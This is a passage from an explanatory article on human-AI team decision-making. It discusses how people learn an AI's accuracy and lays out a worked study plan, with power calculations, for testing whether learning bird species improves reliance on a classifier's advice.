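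When the information is sufficient, Hullman and colleagues can divide a poor result into four kinds of loss. A person may start with the wrong beliefs, misread the display, revise her beliefs badly, or choose badly given what she believes. Better knowledge of the AI would mainly reduce the loss from wrong starting beliefs.

People can learn from feedback how accurate the AI is, but slowly. After 40 shaded birds, an AI with 40% accuracy on them still has a 7% chance of having got most of them right. To judge how well people rely on an AI they understand, researchers should therefore use the later trials or give everyone the AI's record beforehand.

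The condition applies to judgements about people's reasoning. A randomised comparison of people with and without feedback still measures the effect of feedback, even though people without it had no way to find the best answer, but it can't show that those people were irrational. Berger and colleagues cite the same argument as a reason to think the literature is too pessimistic about how well people and AI can work together.

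### A study plan

The following plan tests whether learning the task makes a team more accurate, and whether it does so by improving reliance on AI advice. It uses two sets of four similar bird species and a classifier that, in both sets, is right on 90% of birds in good light and 40% in shade.

| Block | Photographs | What participants do |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 24 | Name birds from both sets without the AI and rate their confidence |
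| Practice | 40 | Name birds from one set with the AI's advice, with or without labelled examples |
| Second test | 24 | Repeat the first test with new photographs |
| Predictions | 12 | See a bird with its species named and predict whether the AI will be right |
| Work with the AI | 60 | Give a first answer and a confidence rating, see the advice, give a final answer |

That makes 160 photographs, fewer than half as many judgments as in the blood-cell experiment, where the median session lasted 48 minutes. Nobody gets feedback on individual photographs, and nobody sees examples in the last block.

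The researcher randomly assigns half the participants to see examples during practice and, separately, half to do the last block with the species they practised on and half with the other set. Before the last block, everyone learns the AI's record in light and shade, and their own score on the second test for the species they are about to see. A rational participant could then decide well whether to believe the AI or themselves. This also keeps knowledge of the AI roughly equal between the groups, so the main remaining difference is knowledge of the birds.

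A fifth group practises without the AI's suggestions. Its members see the same photographs and labelled examples as the examples group, and they also do the last block on the practised species without the AI.

The main outcome is the share of right final answers in the last block. Hullman and colleagues recommend simulating a study before running it, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose participants on their own are right on 60% of birds of either kind, and on 70% if examples have taught them the species. The 2023 experiment found about that difference in learning, though the evidence for it was fragile. A sensible participant follows the AI in good light and her own judgment in shade. If 30 of the 60 photographs are in shade, she gets 27 + 18 = 45 right (75%) without the lesson and 27 + 21 = 48 right (80%) with it. If only 20 are in shade, the same learning adds just 3.3 points because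 her own answer counts on fewer birds, so the plan uses 30.

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ between two groups at the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each is about

$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of people's scores. With a difference of 5 points and a spread of 10, this comes to 63, or 64 with a small correction. The plan depends on an interaction, namely whether examples help more with practised species than with new ones. An interaction compares two differences, each with its own error, so it takes twice as many people per group, or about 128. The four groups that use the AI need 512 people in all. Another 64 are enough for the group that practises alone.

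The study also needs more people if it uses fewer photographs. With 60 photographs and an accuracy of 75%, luck contributes a standard deviation of 5.6 points, so a total standard deviation of 10 points leaves room for real differences between people. With only 16 photographs, luck alone would contribute 10.8 points, and the study would need nearly twice as many people.

The table shows the final accuracy, in per cent, that a sensible participant would reach under three hypotheses.

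| If examples... | Practised species, examples | Practised species, no examples | New species, examples | New species, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| help by teaching these birds | 80 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| help in some other way | 80 | 75 | 80 | 75 |
| do not help the team | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The first row would be strong evidence that learning improves the team. The second row could mean that examples made people more attentive or taught them something general, such as looking at the tail. The second test can help distinguish these possibilities because it covers both sets of species. The third row would count against the hypothesis only if the second test showed that people had learned the birds. With 128 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction extends about 3.5 points on either side of the estimate, so a result near zero would rule out a benefit of 5 points.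 If examples taught nobody anything, the study would have tested only whether examples lead to learning, not whether learning improves the team.

In the first row, all 5 points would come from better first answers and none from better reliance, because the sensible participant follows the AI in good light and herself in shade whether or not she has seen examples. To check whether better reliance also contributes, the researcher can sort the photographs seen by people who learned the birds into four groups (right or wrong, for the person and the AI), then put the sizes of those groups into the formula for team accuracy with the RSR and RAIR of people who didn't learn them. If the formula gives 80% and the people who learned actually score 83%, up to 3 points may come from better reliance. This is an estimate and not a clean experimental comparison, because learning changes which photographs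 count towards each ratio.

An experiment can check whether people have learned when to follow advice by measuring how often they follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. If both rates rise, people may only be deferring more, as in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues.

To achieve complementary team performance (CTP), the people who learned the birds with the AI must score higher than both the AI alone and the group that practised alone. The AI alone gets 65% of the last 60 photographs right. The group that practised alone would get 70% if its members learned as much from the examples as the people who had the AI. A team score of 80% would beat both. But if people learn faster when they have to name every bird themselves, and the group that practised alone also reaches 80%, the team no longer achieves CTP, even though it still scores 15 points higher than the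 AI.
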